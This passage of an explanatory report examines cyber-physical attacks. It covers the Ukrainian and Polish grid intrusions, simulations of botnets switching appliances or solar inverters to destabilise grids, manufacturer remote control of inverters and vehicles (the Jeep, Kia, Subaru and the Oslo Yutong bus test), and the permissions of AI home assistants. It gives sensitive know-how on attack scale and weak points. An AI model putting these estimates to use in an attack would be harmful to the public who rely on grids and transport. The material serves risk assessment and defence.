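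In 2017, the attackers behind Triton broke into the safety system's controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own program. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. Triton caused no lasting damage, but it is evidence of what skilled attackers thought they would need. They targeted the safety system, presumably because hijacking the main controls while it was working would only have caused a shutdown.

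Safety systems also do not protect some victims, because they keep equipment within safe limits, and a radiator can go cold without exceeding those limits. In Lviv, the false readings led the controls to supply too little heat, which is dangerous to residents in January but not to boilers or pipes. A safety system can even help an attacker who only wants an outage, because it normally responds to problems by shutting equipment down.

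On a power grid, protective relays do a similar job. They measure the current and open a breaker when it rises too high, before the fault can burn out a line or a transformer. The attackers in Kyiv in 2016 had a tool for disabling these relays. Slowik found that an elementary programming error made the tool write network addresses backwards, so its messages went to the wrong places and the relays kept working.

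Dragos later published Slowik's reassessment of the attack, which treats the blackout as a first step. On this reading, the attackers wanted to cut the power, prevent operators from seeing the state of the system and then disable the relays. The danger would have come when crews restored power by hand, because nothing would have disconnected a line carrying too much current. Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout* reports that this could have extended the blackout to weeks or months and put workers at risk.

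Even if the code had been correct, the attack might not have damaged equipment. The manufacturer had issued a fix for the relays' flaw in 2015, and transmission stations generally have more than one layer of protection. Switching the power back on doesn't cause an overload by itself, so the attackers would also have needed a fault or a badly overloaded line during the short period when the relays were off.

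### Restraint as an explanation

All this assumes that the attackers did as much harm as they could, but they may have held back. A government might want to frighten a neighbour or test a weapon without starting a larger conflict, and might save its best methods for a war. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* lent some support to this in 2017 by suggesting that the Kyiv attack may have been more a proof of concept than a full demonstration of the malware. If restraint explains the modest results, they are weak evidence of what a less cautious attacker could do with the same access.

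Three of the cases contain evidence that the attackers did less damage than they could have. In 2016 they caused a blackout at one station with software that could have worked at many. In Lviv, Graham and colleagues found no attempt to destroy the controllers, although the attackers could change their firmware. At the Polish farms, the attackers had access that could have threatened generation, but generation continued.

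Other evidence from the same attacks suggests that the attackers wanted more than a limited demonstration. The Kyiv attackers brought a tool for disabling protective relays, which a limited demonstration would not have needed, but it failed because of their own mistake. In Poland, the attackers sent a wiper during freezing weather to a plant that heats the homes of hundreds of thousands of people, but security software stopped it. At the smaller plant, they stopped the turbine but failed to connect to several motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. SecurityWeek quotes Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, as saying that "the motivation was just destruction".

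A government already at war has less reason to hold back, so wartime attacks are another test of whether restraint explains the limited damage. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm targeted high-voltage substations in Ukraine with a new version of Industroyer. Packet Storm's *Sandworm Hackers Attempted A Third Blackout In Ukraine* identifies the group as a unit of Russian military intelligence. At the time, the only confirmed blackouts caused by hackers were still those of 2015 and 2016, so the wartime attempt had no confirmed success. If Russia was behind the Lviv attack, restraint is an odd explanation for it, because Russian missiles had been hitting Ukrainian power stations for more than a year. The attackers may have judged that false readings would keep people cold for longer than a broken controller would.

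The test is harder to apply to Poland because investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska links the attack to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* connects that group to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, and notes that other firms suspect Sandworm. Either group might well have chosen its targets with some care, since Poland is a NATO member, but whoever attacked the heat plants doesn't seem to have limited the damage once inside.

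Restraint therefore probably explains some of the choice of targets but little of the result. Manual operation, backups, spare grid capacity and the attackers' own errors did more to limit the effects. Hand-operated breakers will work just as well against the next attacker, but that attacker may test the software first, and a single test on a real relay would have exposed the backwards addresses.

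The known attacks are also a biased sample. A government that has entered a utility's network and is waiting for a war has reason to avoid detection. Its intrusion would cause no outage to investigate, so the four cases can't show how common such intrusions are.

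## Switching many home appliances or solar inverters at once

The attackers in Ukraine cut the power by opening breakers in substations. An attacker could also try to disturb a grid without touching the utility's equipment, by switching many home appliances or solar inverters on or off at once. Each home has a tiny effect, but the effects add up because the devices share one power supply. Nobody has publicly reported a blackout caused this way, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

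### Why supply and demand must match

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so when someone turns on a kettle, the extra energy comes at first from the motion of the generators in power stations. The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and both rise when supply exceeds demand.

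The frequency initially changes at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between supply and demand, and S is the total rated capacity of the generators spinning on the grid. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in their motion could supply their full rated output.

Suppose Europe has 300 GW of generators running, with an H of 5 seconds, and suddenly loses 3 GW of supply. The spinning generators store 5 × 300 = 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and the shortage drains 3 gigawatt-seconds, or 0.2%, each second. Because this energy depends on the square of the generators' speed, their speed falls by half that percentage, 0.1% a second. On a 50 Hz grid, that is 0.05 Hz per second, the same result the formula gives, 50 × 3 / (2 × 5 × 300) = 0.05.

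A sudden 3 GW rise in demand has the same initial effect. To cause one, an attacker would have to switch on 750,000 idle 4 kW water heaters at once. If one heater in eight was already running, the attacker would need about 857,000. They would also all have to be on the same grid, whereas the roughly 600,000 devices infected by Mirai were scattered around the world.

At 0.05 Hz per second, the frequency would take 20 seconds to fall to 49 Hz, where European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes two responses that normally come first. Within seconds, primary control increases the flow of steam or water driving the generators, which stops the fall but usually leaves the frequency a little low. Over the next few minutes, secondary control adds generation to return the frequency to normal.

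Continental Europe keeps 3 GW of primary reserve, which must be fully active within 30 seconds. If that reserve rose steadily from zero and nothing else helped, the frequency in the example would fall by about 0.75 Hz, to 49.25 Hz, and no customer would lose power. The real response can be much better. When two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time in 2023, Europe lost 2.66 GW and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe.

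Europe's grid can absorb a sudden power shortage of roughly 3 GW. A larger one lowers the grid's frequency enough to trigger load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers until demand matches supply again. Operators set load shedding to act first because at still lower frequencies, generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

### Two simulations that disagree

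Soltan and colleagues simulated what would happen if a botnet of internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and ovens all switched on at once. To study frequency, they used a standard test grid with nine junctions and 315 MW of demand, about as much as one city, because they had no detailed model of a large grid. To study overloaded lines, they used real data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008.

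A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) added a more detailed model of the grid's protective equipment. The simulations used a real North American grid with more than 5,000 junctions and about 82 GW of demand. The paper doesn't name the grid, by agreement with its operator.

| Study | Simulated grid | Rise in demand | 1 kW air conditioners needed | Predicted result |
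|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Nine-junction test grid | 30% | About 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | 1% | About 180,000 | One line fails, nobody loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | 10% | About 1.8 million | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2008 | 1% | About 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
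| Huang and colleagues | North American grid | 1% | About 820,000 | No protection needs to act |
| Huang and colleagues | North American grid | 10% | Over 8 million | Load shedding cuts off 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | North American grid | 30% | About 24 million | Load shedding cuts off 25%; the grid starts to split into separate parts, but there is no total blackout |

The figure of 90,000 air conditioners applies to a grid the size of a city. Raising demand by 30% on a 300 GW European grid would take 90 million of them.

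Huang and colleagues ran the clearest test of why the studies disagree, using the same nine-junction grid. When they raised demand by 15% without load shedding, every generator disconnected and the whole grid lost power. With load shedding at the settings used in Texas, 15% of demand lost power and the generators kept running. *BlackIoT* left out this protection, and Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that such omissions might make their cascade results a worst case.

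The Polish result depends on how overloaded lines behave. Electricity divides among the available lines according to physical laws, so extra demand can push one line past its limit. If that line disconnects, its share moves to others, which may then fail too. Soltan and colleagues assumed that a line disconnects as soon as it exceeds its rated capacity. Real protective relays act after a delay, which is longer when the overload is small. Huang and colleagues modelled that delay, but they also set the relays to act only above twice a line's limit. That threshold may be too high, because an overloaded line heats up and sags, and can touch a tree. Sagging lines in Ohio helped to start the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada.

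Huang and colleagues were also surprised that a 1% rise in demand could bring down a grid. Operators have to run their grids so that any single component can fail without customers losing power. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case it loses two nuclear units, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. Huang and colleagues concluded that the simulated Polish grid didn't meet this standard. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, pointing out that extra demand strains different lines than the loss of a power station does.

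Huang and colleagues have the better argument about a 1% rise in demand. In Soltan's own simulations, the 2004 grid survived the rise that brought down the 2008 grid, so the collapse seems to depend on how close the lines already were to their limits. But Huang and colleagues also predict serious harm from larger attacks. With a 10% rise, load shedding would cut off about 4.1 GW. If each home uses 3 kW, that is nearly 1.4 million homes, about six times the number of customers who lost power in Ukraine in 2015.

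Huang and colleagues assumed that the compromised devices were spread evenly across the grid and that every protection worked as intended, though they note that some past blackouts grew because a misconfigured device failed to act. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) argues that an attacker who knew more about the grid could mount more sophisticated attacks, but these would require the sort of local knowledge that *BlackIoT* had treated as unnecessary.

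Getting control of enough appliances would be hard too. Soltan and colleagues estimated that smart thermostats in North America could control 35 GW of air conditioning in 2018, assuming 17.5 million homes with two air conditioners each. To switch on all 35 GW, an attacker would need control of every brand of thermostat, and every air conditioner would have to be off beforehand. Air conditioners also take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which gives the grid's primary control time to respond, but water heaters don't have this delay.

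Grid operators could prepare by leaving more spare capacity on their lines. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes ways to set each generator's output so that a sudden change in demand wouldn't immediately overload any line. In tests on a 39-junction model of New England's grid, this kind of planning raised operating costs by about 6% and protected against a 9% rise in demand, Route Fifty (2019) reported. That is a high daily cost for protection against an attack that nobody has carried out. That year, an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory judged such attacks unlikely but thought the risk could grow.

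### Solar inverters and the servers that command them

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that the grid uses. A modern inverter contains a small computer that can reduce or stop the panels' output. Most home inverters take commands and software updates from the manufacturer's server.

To control 750,000 water heaters, an attacker would have to break into them in large numbers, probably across many brands. A single solar manufacturer's server may already control inverters with as much combined power, and a person or AI agent who broke into that server wouldn't have to break into each inverter.

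SolarPower Europe gives the best public figures on how much solar capacity each manufacturer can control remotely. Europe had about 337 GW of solar in 2024, 65% of it on roofs. Between 2015 and 2023, Huawei shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe, Sungrow 54 GW and the German firm SMA 30 GW. DNV assumed that each manufacturer could control 70% of its inverters remotely, and counted seven that could control more than 10 GW each. Based on the shipment figures DNV published, only six exceed 10 GW, and Growatt, the seventh largest, could control about 9 GW.

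This method probably overstates direct control, because it counts large solar farms. DNV itself says that manufacturers don't usually have direct access to those once they are running, though they still supply software updates. A more cautious estimate for Huawei could go as follows:

1. Start with the 114 GW that it shipped.
2. Keep only the 65% on roofs, assuming that Huawei's customers match the European average. That leaves about 74 GW.
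3. Assume that 70% of these are online, which leaves 52 GW. DNV thinks the true share is above 90%.
4. Assume that the panels are producing half their rated power. That leaves 26 GW.

That is still almost nine times Europe's primary reserve. The same calculation gives about 7 GW for SMA and 3 GW for Growatt. At night, all of these figures fall to zero.

DNV found that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have "significant implications for Europe's power grid". In the French example in the same study, however, a loss of 2.66 GW had little effect on the grid. The main concern in DNV's simulations was voltage. Inverters help regulate local voltage as well as supplying power, so a sudden change in many of them could cause nearby generators or lines to disconnect. DNV didn't know how well existing voltage controls would counter this, and it withheld its detailed results as too sensitive to publish.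 Outsiders therefore can't check the 3 GW figure, and it shouldn't be read as the amount that would cause a blackout.

The concern about voltage is realistic, though. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and European investigators traced the blackout to a cascade of excessive voltages. They found no sign of a cyberattack.

### Flaws found by security companies

An outsider would still have to get into a manufacturer's system or its inverters. Most of the evidence on how hard that is comes from companies that sell security products and so have a commercial interest in finding problems.

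Forescout (2025) announced 46 new flaws in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, three of the world's ten leading inverter makers, and warned that some of the flaws could let attackers take control of inverters. *SUN:DOWN*, the Forescout research project behind the announcement, also catalogued 93 flaws that were already public, and rated 80% of those as high or critical in severity. According to Elektor Magazine's *Solar Power Inverters*, Forescout had examined six manufacturers, including Huawei, and the makers have since fixed all 46 new flaws. The fixes make the manufacturers' own servers safer, but an inverter on a roof is safer only once someone installs the update. DNV found that low-cost manufacturers seldom issue updates, and that default passwords were very common in solar plants of every size.

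In 2024, another security company, Bitdefender, described flaws in the management platforms of two Chinese firms, Solarman and Deye. *60 Hurts per Second* puts the solar capacity behind these platforms at 195 GW, a fifth of the world's solar output, and claims this is enough to power the entire United States. That claim is badly wrong, because US demand peaked at about 500 GW in the winter of 2017, by the figure Soltan and colleagues use, and solar panels produce their full rated output for only a small part of the year. But even a few per cent of 195 GW is a lot of power for two companies' platforms to control.

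Known attacks on solar equipment have been far smaller. In PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’*, Uri Sadot, who runs a solar security consultancy, listed an attack on 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis and other attacks in Ukraine. In the December 2025 attack in Poland, attackers damaged the solar farms' controllers, but the farms kept generating.

In May 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Utilities usually put inverters behind firewalls to stop them from communicating directly with China, according to TechCentral's reprint of the story. A hidden cellular radio could bypass those firewalls, but its presence wouldn't show what anyone intended to do with it. In most homes, such a radio would add little because the manufacturer already has an ordinary connection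 to the inverter.

### The Deye shutdown of November 2024

The clearest example of inverters being stopped remotely involved no known intruder. On 15 November 2024, Deye inverters stopped working in the United States and several other countries, according to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity. An on-screen message told owners they couldn't use the product in their country and gave a company to contact.

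The cause seems to have been a dispute over sales. Deye makes inverters for the US company Sol-Ark, which has had exclusive rights to sell them in the United States since 2018, but other companies had been selling Deye-branded ones there. BornCity also collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica, and says inverters without an internet connection kept working. One reader wrote, in an unverified comment, that a house in Costa Rica had no power or running water for 16 days, until Deye sent a code to unlock the inverter.

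Deye gave a different account in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, saying that only "a few inverters" in the United States had shown the message and that nobody had controlled them remotely. It said the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and that this check had triggered the message automatically. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions.

If offline inverters did keep working, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a check that stops only internet-connected inverters is a form of remote control even if no employee presses a button. Nobody has published a count of the affected inverters or reported any effect on a grid. The case suggests that a manufacturer can design inverters so that it can stop them after people have bought and installed them, and that it may do so for purely commercial reasons.

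### European restrictions

SolarPower Europe asked the EU to prevent companies from outside the EU and other trusted countries from controlling large numbers of energy devices. It cited a rule Lithuania was exploring that would require high-risk companies to leave remote maintenance and updates to third parties. The association's warning is more credible because it was asking for regulation of its own industry, although European manufacturers could gain from limits on their Chinese competitors.

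The European Commission has since concentrated on who makes the equipment. *Impacts of the EU inverter ban* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the Commission was restricting EU funding for solar projects that use Chinese-made inverters. In September, the Commission turned down requests for more time, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). The details were still changing that month, and *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would have targeted individual high-risk suppliers instead of whole countries. In October, an expert group advised the Commission to restrict such suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems, according to *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

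The effect of the EU's inverter restrictions on solar deployment looks moderate. *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to reduce new solar and storage installations in the EU by 3% between 2027 and 2030.

The US communications regulator has instead added all foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk, according to SunSpec, a solar standards group. To count as domestic, an inverter must be made in a US factory, and US-made parts must make up at least 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. An inverter made in Germany would therefore count as foreign.

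Restrictions on suppliers address the fear that a government could order a manufacturer to misuse its access. They do much less against an outsider who breaks in. SMA is German, yet Forescout found flaws in its products. By the estimate above, SMA's server could reach about 7 GW. Limits on new equipment also leave in place the roughly 350 GW of inverters that manufacturers shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023.

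Limiting how quickly devices can respond would help against both threats. British rules already require home car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start or stop, so that they don't all switch together. If 3 GW of inverters each waited a random time of up to ten minutes before acting on a stop command, the grid would lose only about 150 MW in the first 30 seconds, and operators would have time to bring in other generation. The delay would have to be built into the inverter, since an intruder on the server could switch off a delay there. An intruder who could also send the inverters new software might still remove the delay, unless updates went out slowly or needed a second company's approval.

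## Connected cars and buses

Car manufacturers send commands to vehicles through their own servers, as solar manufacturers do with inverters. Most of these commands are conveniences, such as unlocking the doors, and they don't include steering or braking. But researchers have found a way to steer a car and disable its brakes over a mobile network, and some manufacturers can now change a vehicle's software remotely.

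### Two layers of a connected vehicle

When an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the manufacturer's server checks that the car belongs to that account and forwards the command to a modem in the car. The server accepts only a few commands, typically to locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop the engine, and sound the horn. Someone who takes over an account can send only those commands.

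Driving a car depends on an internal network that connects dozens of small computers, including separate ones for the anti-lock brakes, power steering and engine. Most cars use a type of network called a CAN bus, which, like Modbus, doesn't check who sent an ordinary message.

Several barriers separate the app's commands from the driving controls. The server has no steering command to forward. Inside the car, a separate chip often controls which messages pass from the entertainment system to the internal network. The brake and steering computers also ignore some messages that don't fit what the car is doing, such as a mechanic's test command when the car is moving fast.

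The security engineers Valasek and Miller (2015) recount in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* how researchers began to test these barriers. In 2010, teams from two US universities shut off a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut a cable. The next year the same teams broke into a car remotely, through the radio's music player, Bluetooth and the built-in modem, but they didn't say which car they had used.

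### The Jeep Cherokee

Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller wanted to show that a remote attack worked on an ordinary car, and to name the car. They compared the designs of many vehicles in 2014 and chose a Jeep Cherokee, which had many possible ways in, a simple internal layout and a computer that could steer it into a parking space. Fortune (2015) reported that the pair had spent the past year on the work. They had a head start because they had already spent a year working out which messages controlled a Ford and a Toyota.

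The Jeep's entertainment system accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network, and a flaw let Valasek and Miller run their own programs on it. They could then change the radio and the air conditioning, but they couldn't reach the brakes, because the system's main chip had no direct access to the internal network. They installed altered software on a second chip that did have access, and could then send messages to the engine, brakes and steering.

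In July 2015, hackers miles away cut the transmission of a Jeep that WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg was driving on a highway. Greenberg narrowly avoided a truck, rolled down an exit ramp and got the transmission back by switching the ignition off and on, according to his account quoted in Schneier (2015), *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*. The hackers later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*.

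| What they could affect | When it worked |
|---|---|
| Radio, air conditioning, display | No speed limit reported |
| Door locks, turn signals, rev counter | No speed limit reported |
| Transmission | On the highway |
| Engine shutdown, brake failure, full control of steering | Low speed only |

Most of the Jeep's computers ignored mechanics' commands above roughly 5 to 10 miles an hour. One of those commands bleeds the brakes, which leaves the driver unable to brake while it runs. On the Toyota, the researchers could apply the brakes by sending false messages more often than the car's own computer sent real ones. Steering the Jeep was harder because it was designed to detect such conflicts and switch off the affected feature. To turn the wheel, the researchers first had to stop the parking computer from sending messages, using a mechanic's command that also worked only at low speed.

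An attacker could probably do more than these limits suggest. Valasek and Miller put little effort into the driving controls because their main interest was remote access, and they note that forging the speed reading might defeat the speed check. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said the cars' safety systems lessen such an attack but do not completely prevent it.

They told Fiat Chrysler about the flaw in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told the company that it could be reached over the mobile network. Fiat Chrysler released a fix on 16 July, five days before WIRED published its article. On 24 July it recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack needed. After Sprint's change, even cars without the fix could be attacked only from close by.

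### Kia and Subaru accounts

Sam Curry and fellow researchers took a different approach and broke into manufacturers' websites. They didn't touch the cars' internal networks.

In June 2024, researchers found that anyone could register as a dealer on a Kia website, and that a dealer's account could assign a car to a new owner. Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes a tool that took a licence plate number and gave the researchers control of the car's remote functions in about 30 seconds. Depending on the model, they could locate, unlock and start the car, sound its horn and use its cameras. The owner received no notification, and the attack worked whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's online service.

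Curry doesn't say how many cars were affected. He writes that the method worked on "pretty much any Kia vehicle made after 2013", but according to his own list, many of the older models could only be located, and some couldn't be reached at all. Kia told the researchers that it had fixed the flaw 64 days after they reported it, and that nobody had used it maliciously.

Five months later, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru staff website by resetting an employee's password, which the site allowed without any confirmation. Curry says in *Hacking Subaru* that the account gave them access to every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could locate, lock, unlock, start and stop any of these cars, and see where it had been over the past year. A friend agreed to a test and watched her car unlock. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and they published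 the details in January 2025.

The "stop" command in such apps normally switches off an engine that the owner has started remotely, and Curry doesn't report stopping a car that someone was driving. The most likely harms were theft and stalking. But around 2022, a group that included Curry had examined more than a dozen car companies and found flaws that gave more serious access. Those flaws would have let attackers disable the starters of some of an estimated 15.5 million vehicles, as well as locate and unlock them.

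These were ordinary website flaws, so an AI agent would not need to know how a car works to find them. Fixing them leaves staff access in place. Curry points out that a car company employee in Texas can look up a customer in California without setting off any alarm, because that is part of the job. Anyone who takes over an employee's account can do the same.

### The Oslo bus test

A software update can affect a vehicle much more than a remote unlock can, because it can change which commands the vehicle accepts and how it responds to them. Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, examined this in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. Ruter published the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

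Unlike a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could receive updates remotely, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The connection also gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. According to Fortune (2025), nobody could drive the bus remotely, and its cameras weren't connected to the internet.

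According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Yutong also called remote control "technically impossible". Much of both accounts could be true, because Ruter described what the connection allows and Yutong mostly described how it uses the connection. But "technically impossible" is harder to reconcile with Ruter's finding, unless Yutong means only that it can't steer or accelerate a bus.

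An outsider might also use this connection. Ruter reports that experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, and that the provider has since fixed them. If several manufacturers use the platform, one flaw could expose more than one make of vehicle.

The Yutong bus was easy to isolate because it had only one external connection. Bus-News reports that staff can cut this connection by removing the SIM card. newmobility.news' *Worries about Chinese Yutong buses' remotely operated 'kill switch'* (2025) reports that Norway has 850 Yutong buses. If each removal took ten minutes, removing all their SIM cards would take about 142 hours, or one day's work for 18 mechanics. Removing the cards would help only if the mechanics did it before a harmful update arrived.

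Ruter instead chose to build firewalls and delay incoming signals, so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches a bus. It also tightened its requirements for new buses. It wants to act before the next generation arrives, because more driver assistance will connect more of a bus's systems to each other. The Jeep case supports this concern, since the researchers steered the car through its parking assistance.

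### Responses from governments and buyers

The most detailed government response is Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from Norway's transport ministry. The ministry stresses that the weakness can affect any modern bus, whatever its fuel or country of origin. It considers Chinese actors unlikely to attack their own country's vehicle brands. Its main concern is supplier concentration, because an attack on one supplier could disable a considerable share of the fleet.

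Norway's roads agency expects that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. Norway's rule that new city buses must be emission-free has helped raise that share. The ministry proposed adding a security exemption to the rule and issuing guidance that asks counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from security partners. NHO Transport (2025), the bus companies' trade association, had complained that the national security authority's statements were too vague to turn into specifications.

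Denmark had 262 Yutong buses, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025) says that Movia, the transport agency for the Copenhagen area, began to review the risk of remote deactivation. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that the consultancy EY then found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and didn't test a bus, so its review is weaker evidence than Ruter's about what Yutong could do. Movia also had a financial reason to be cautious about choosing European buses, which it estimated would cost an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year.

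British investigators agreed in January 2026 that someone could technically disable Yutong buses remotely, RSIS reports. In May, the transport secretary told Parliament that the UK's Yutong buses get their updates in workshops, not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). If operators keep to this practice, it would prevent anyone from tampering with the buses through remote updates, but a connection that stays open for diagnostics would still need its own limits. About 600 of England's buses, or 2%, are made by Yutong.

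Private cars have also drawn official scrutiny. AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026) reports that in November more than a dozen members of the European Parliament asked for a security assessment of the Chinese carmaker BYD. The US military had banned BYD cars from its Kadena Air Base the month before, without detailing its concerns. Meanwhile, China will require new cars with driver assistance to support remote management, according to Kong (2026) in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*.

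### Attacks outside the laboratory

The Jeep, Kia, Subaru and Oslo cases were all tests by people who reported what they found. Criminals use electronics to steal cars, but usually from a few metres away. At least two real attacks over a network have stopped or moved large numbers of vehicles, and neither involved taking over the controls of a moving car.

In 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop honking. The dealership that sold the cars had fitted them with devices that let it disable the ignition if a customer missed payments. WIRED reported at the time that police had arrested a former employee of the dealership, who had allegedly used a colleague's account on the website that controlled the devices. The devices couldn't stop a car that was already running, which probably prevented crashes.

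In September 2022, attackers placed fake bookings with the Russian company Yandex Taxi, sending dozens of drivers to one address in Moscow. The resulting traffic jam lasted about 40 minutes. The attackers could move the cars without accessing the vehicles' computers because the drivers followed the app's instructions.

Two is a minimum, since a manufacturer might never learn of an attack or might not disclose it. EconoTimes notes that Ruter reported no shutdown of a Yutong bus.

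### What one server could do to a fleet

An intruder with a flaw like Kia's would still have to take over each car separately. At 30 seconds each, taking over a million cars one at a time would take 347 days. A program that handled 1,000 at once would need a little over eight hours, if it had a list of the cars, the servers could keep up and nobody noticed. Subaru's 16-hour repair was fast, but the 16 hours began only when the researchers told the company.

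A harmful update could affect a fleet more deeply, because the manufacturer's system already sends updates to many vehicles. Norway's buses carried 459 million passengers in 2025, or about 1.26 million a day. If one manufacturer supplied 30% of the fleet and all its buses stopped, about 380,000 passenger trips a day would be lost, assuming every bus carries the same number of passengers. Stopping every Yutong bus in England today would affect about one bus in 50, but a much larger share in a town that had bought most of its buses from Yutong.

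A driver can limit the harm from an attack on a moving vehicle, as Greenberg did by coasting off the highway. In most cars, the steering wheel and brake pedal still have a physical connection to the wheels and brakes. But some backups share a network with the systems they back up, as the Jeep's electronic parking brake did with its anti-lock brakes. A driver can also do little about a car that won't start, and driverless taxis have no driver to take over. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road, partly because so many requested help from remote staff at once.

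Signed updates protect against altered software. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the update file, and the vehicle uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone has changed the file, the check fails and the vehicle refuses to install it. An effective signature check on the Jeep's second chip would have prevented Valasek and Miller from reaching the brakes. Signing would not stop a harmful update from the manufacturer, or from an intruder who could get the manufacturer's systems to sign it. A delay like Ruter's can help in those cases, if the staff who inspect the update can recognise what is wrong with it. Sending each update to a few vehicles first would also limit how many a bad one could disable.

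Manufacturers can also shut down the server, which stops further commands. Most cars will still start with an ordinary key, and their owners lose only the app. But a shutdown doesn't repair vehicles that have already installed harmful software, and it cuts off the quickest way to send them a fix. If mechanics had to spend half an hour on each of 1.4 million vehicles, the number in the Jeep recall, the repairs would take 700,000 hours.

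## Homes, buildings and plants that AI systems are permitted to operate

Many owners deliberately give AI systems control of their equipment, for example by connecting their heating to a voice assistant. People have connected hundreds of millions of home devices this way. Operators of industrial plants have been more cautious, and most of their AI systems advise staff instead of controlling equipment directly.

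### What home assistants may operate

Large language models reached many homes through updates to products people already owned. Google's *Gemini for Home* opened more than 800 million connected devices to Gemini, the company's AI model, without requiring any changes from manufacturers. Amazon says there are over 600 million Alexa devices. Gülen (2026) reports that 97% of the devices Amazon has ever shipped can run Alexa+, the version built on generative AI, which would be about 580 million.

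Both figures count devices, not homes. Google's covers the lamps, thermostats and other equipment on its platform, while Amazon's covers the speakers, screens and other products people use to talk to Alexa. Many homes have several of these devices, some have products from both companies, and some of the devices are probably unused. If the average home on Google's platform had eight devices, 800 million devices would mean 100 million homes.

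Use also seems to be growing. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) reports that customers engage with Alexa two to three times as much as before, though this engagement includes searches and bookings as well as home control. In May, Google (2026) invited service providers to bundle its paid home subscription with their own services, so some households may get an AI assistant as part of another contract.

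Google publishes some limits on what Gemini may do in a home:

- **Allowed.** Gemini can operate lights, power, heating and cooling, window coverings and televisions, according to the rules quoted by Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*.
- **Not allowed.** Gemini can't unlock a door. Google has it open the ordinary Google Home app or provide a link, so that the user can do it there.
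- **Partly restricted.** In 2024, Google also blocked some actions on gates, cameras and garage doors.

Alexa can unlock many locks, but Amazon has long required the owner to turn this feature on and then speak a PIN.

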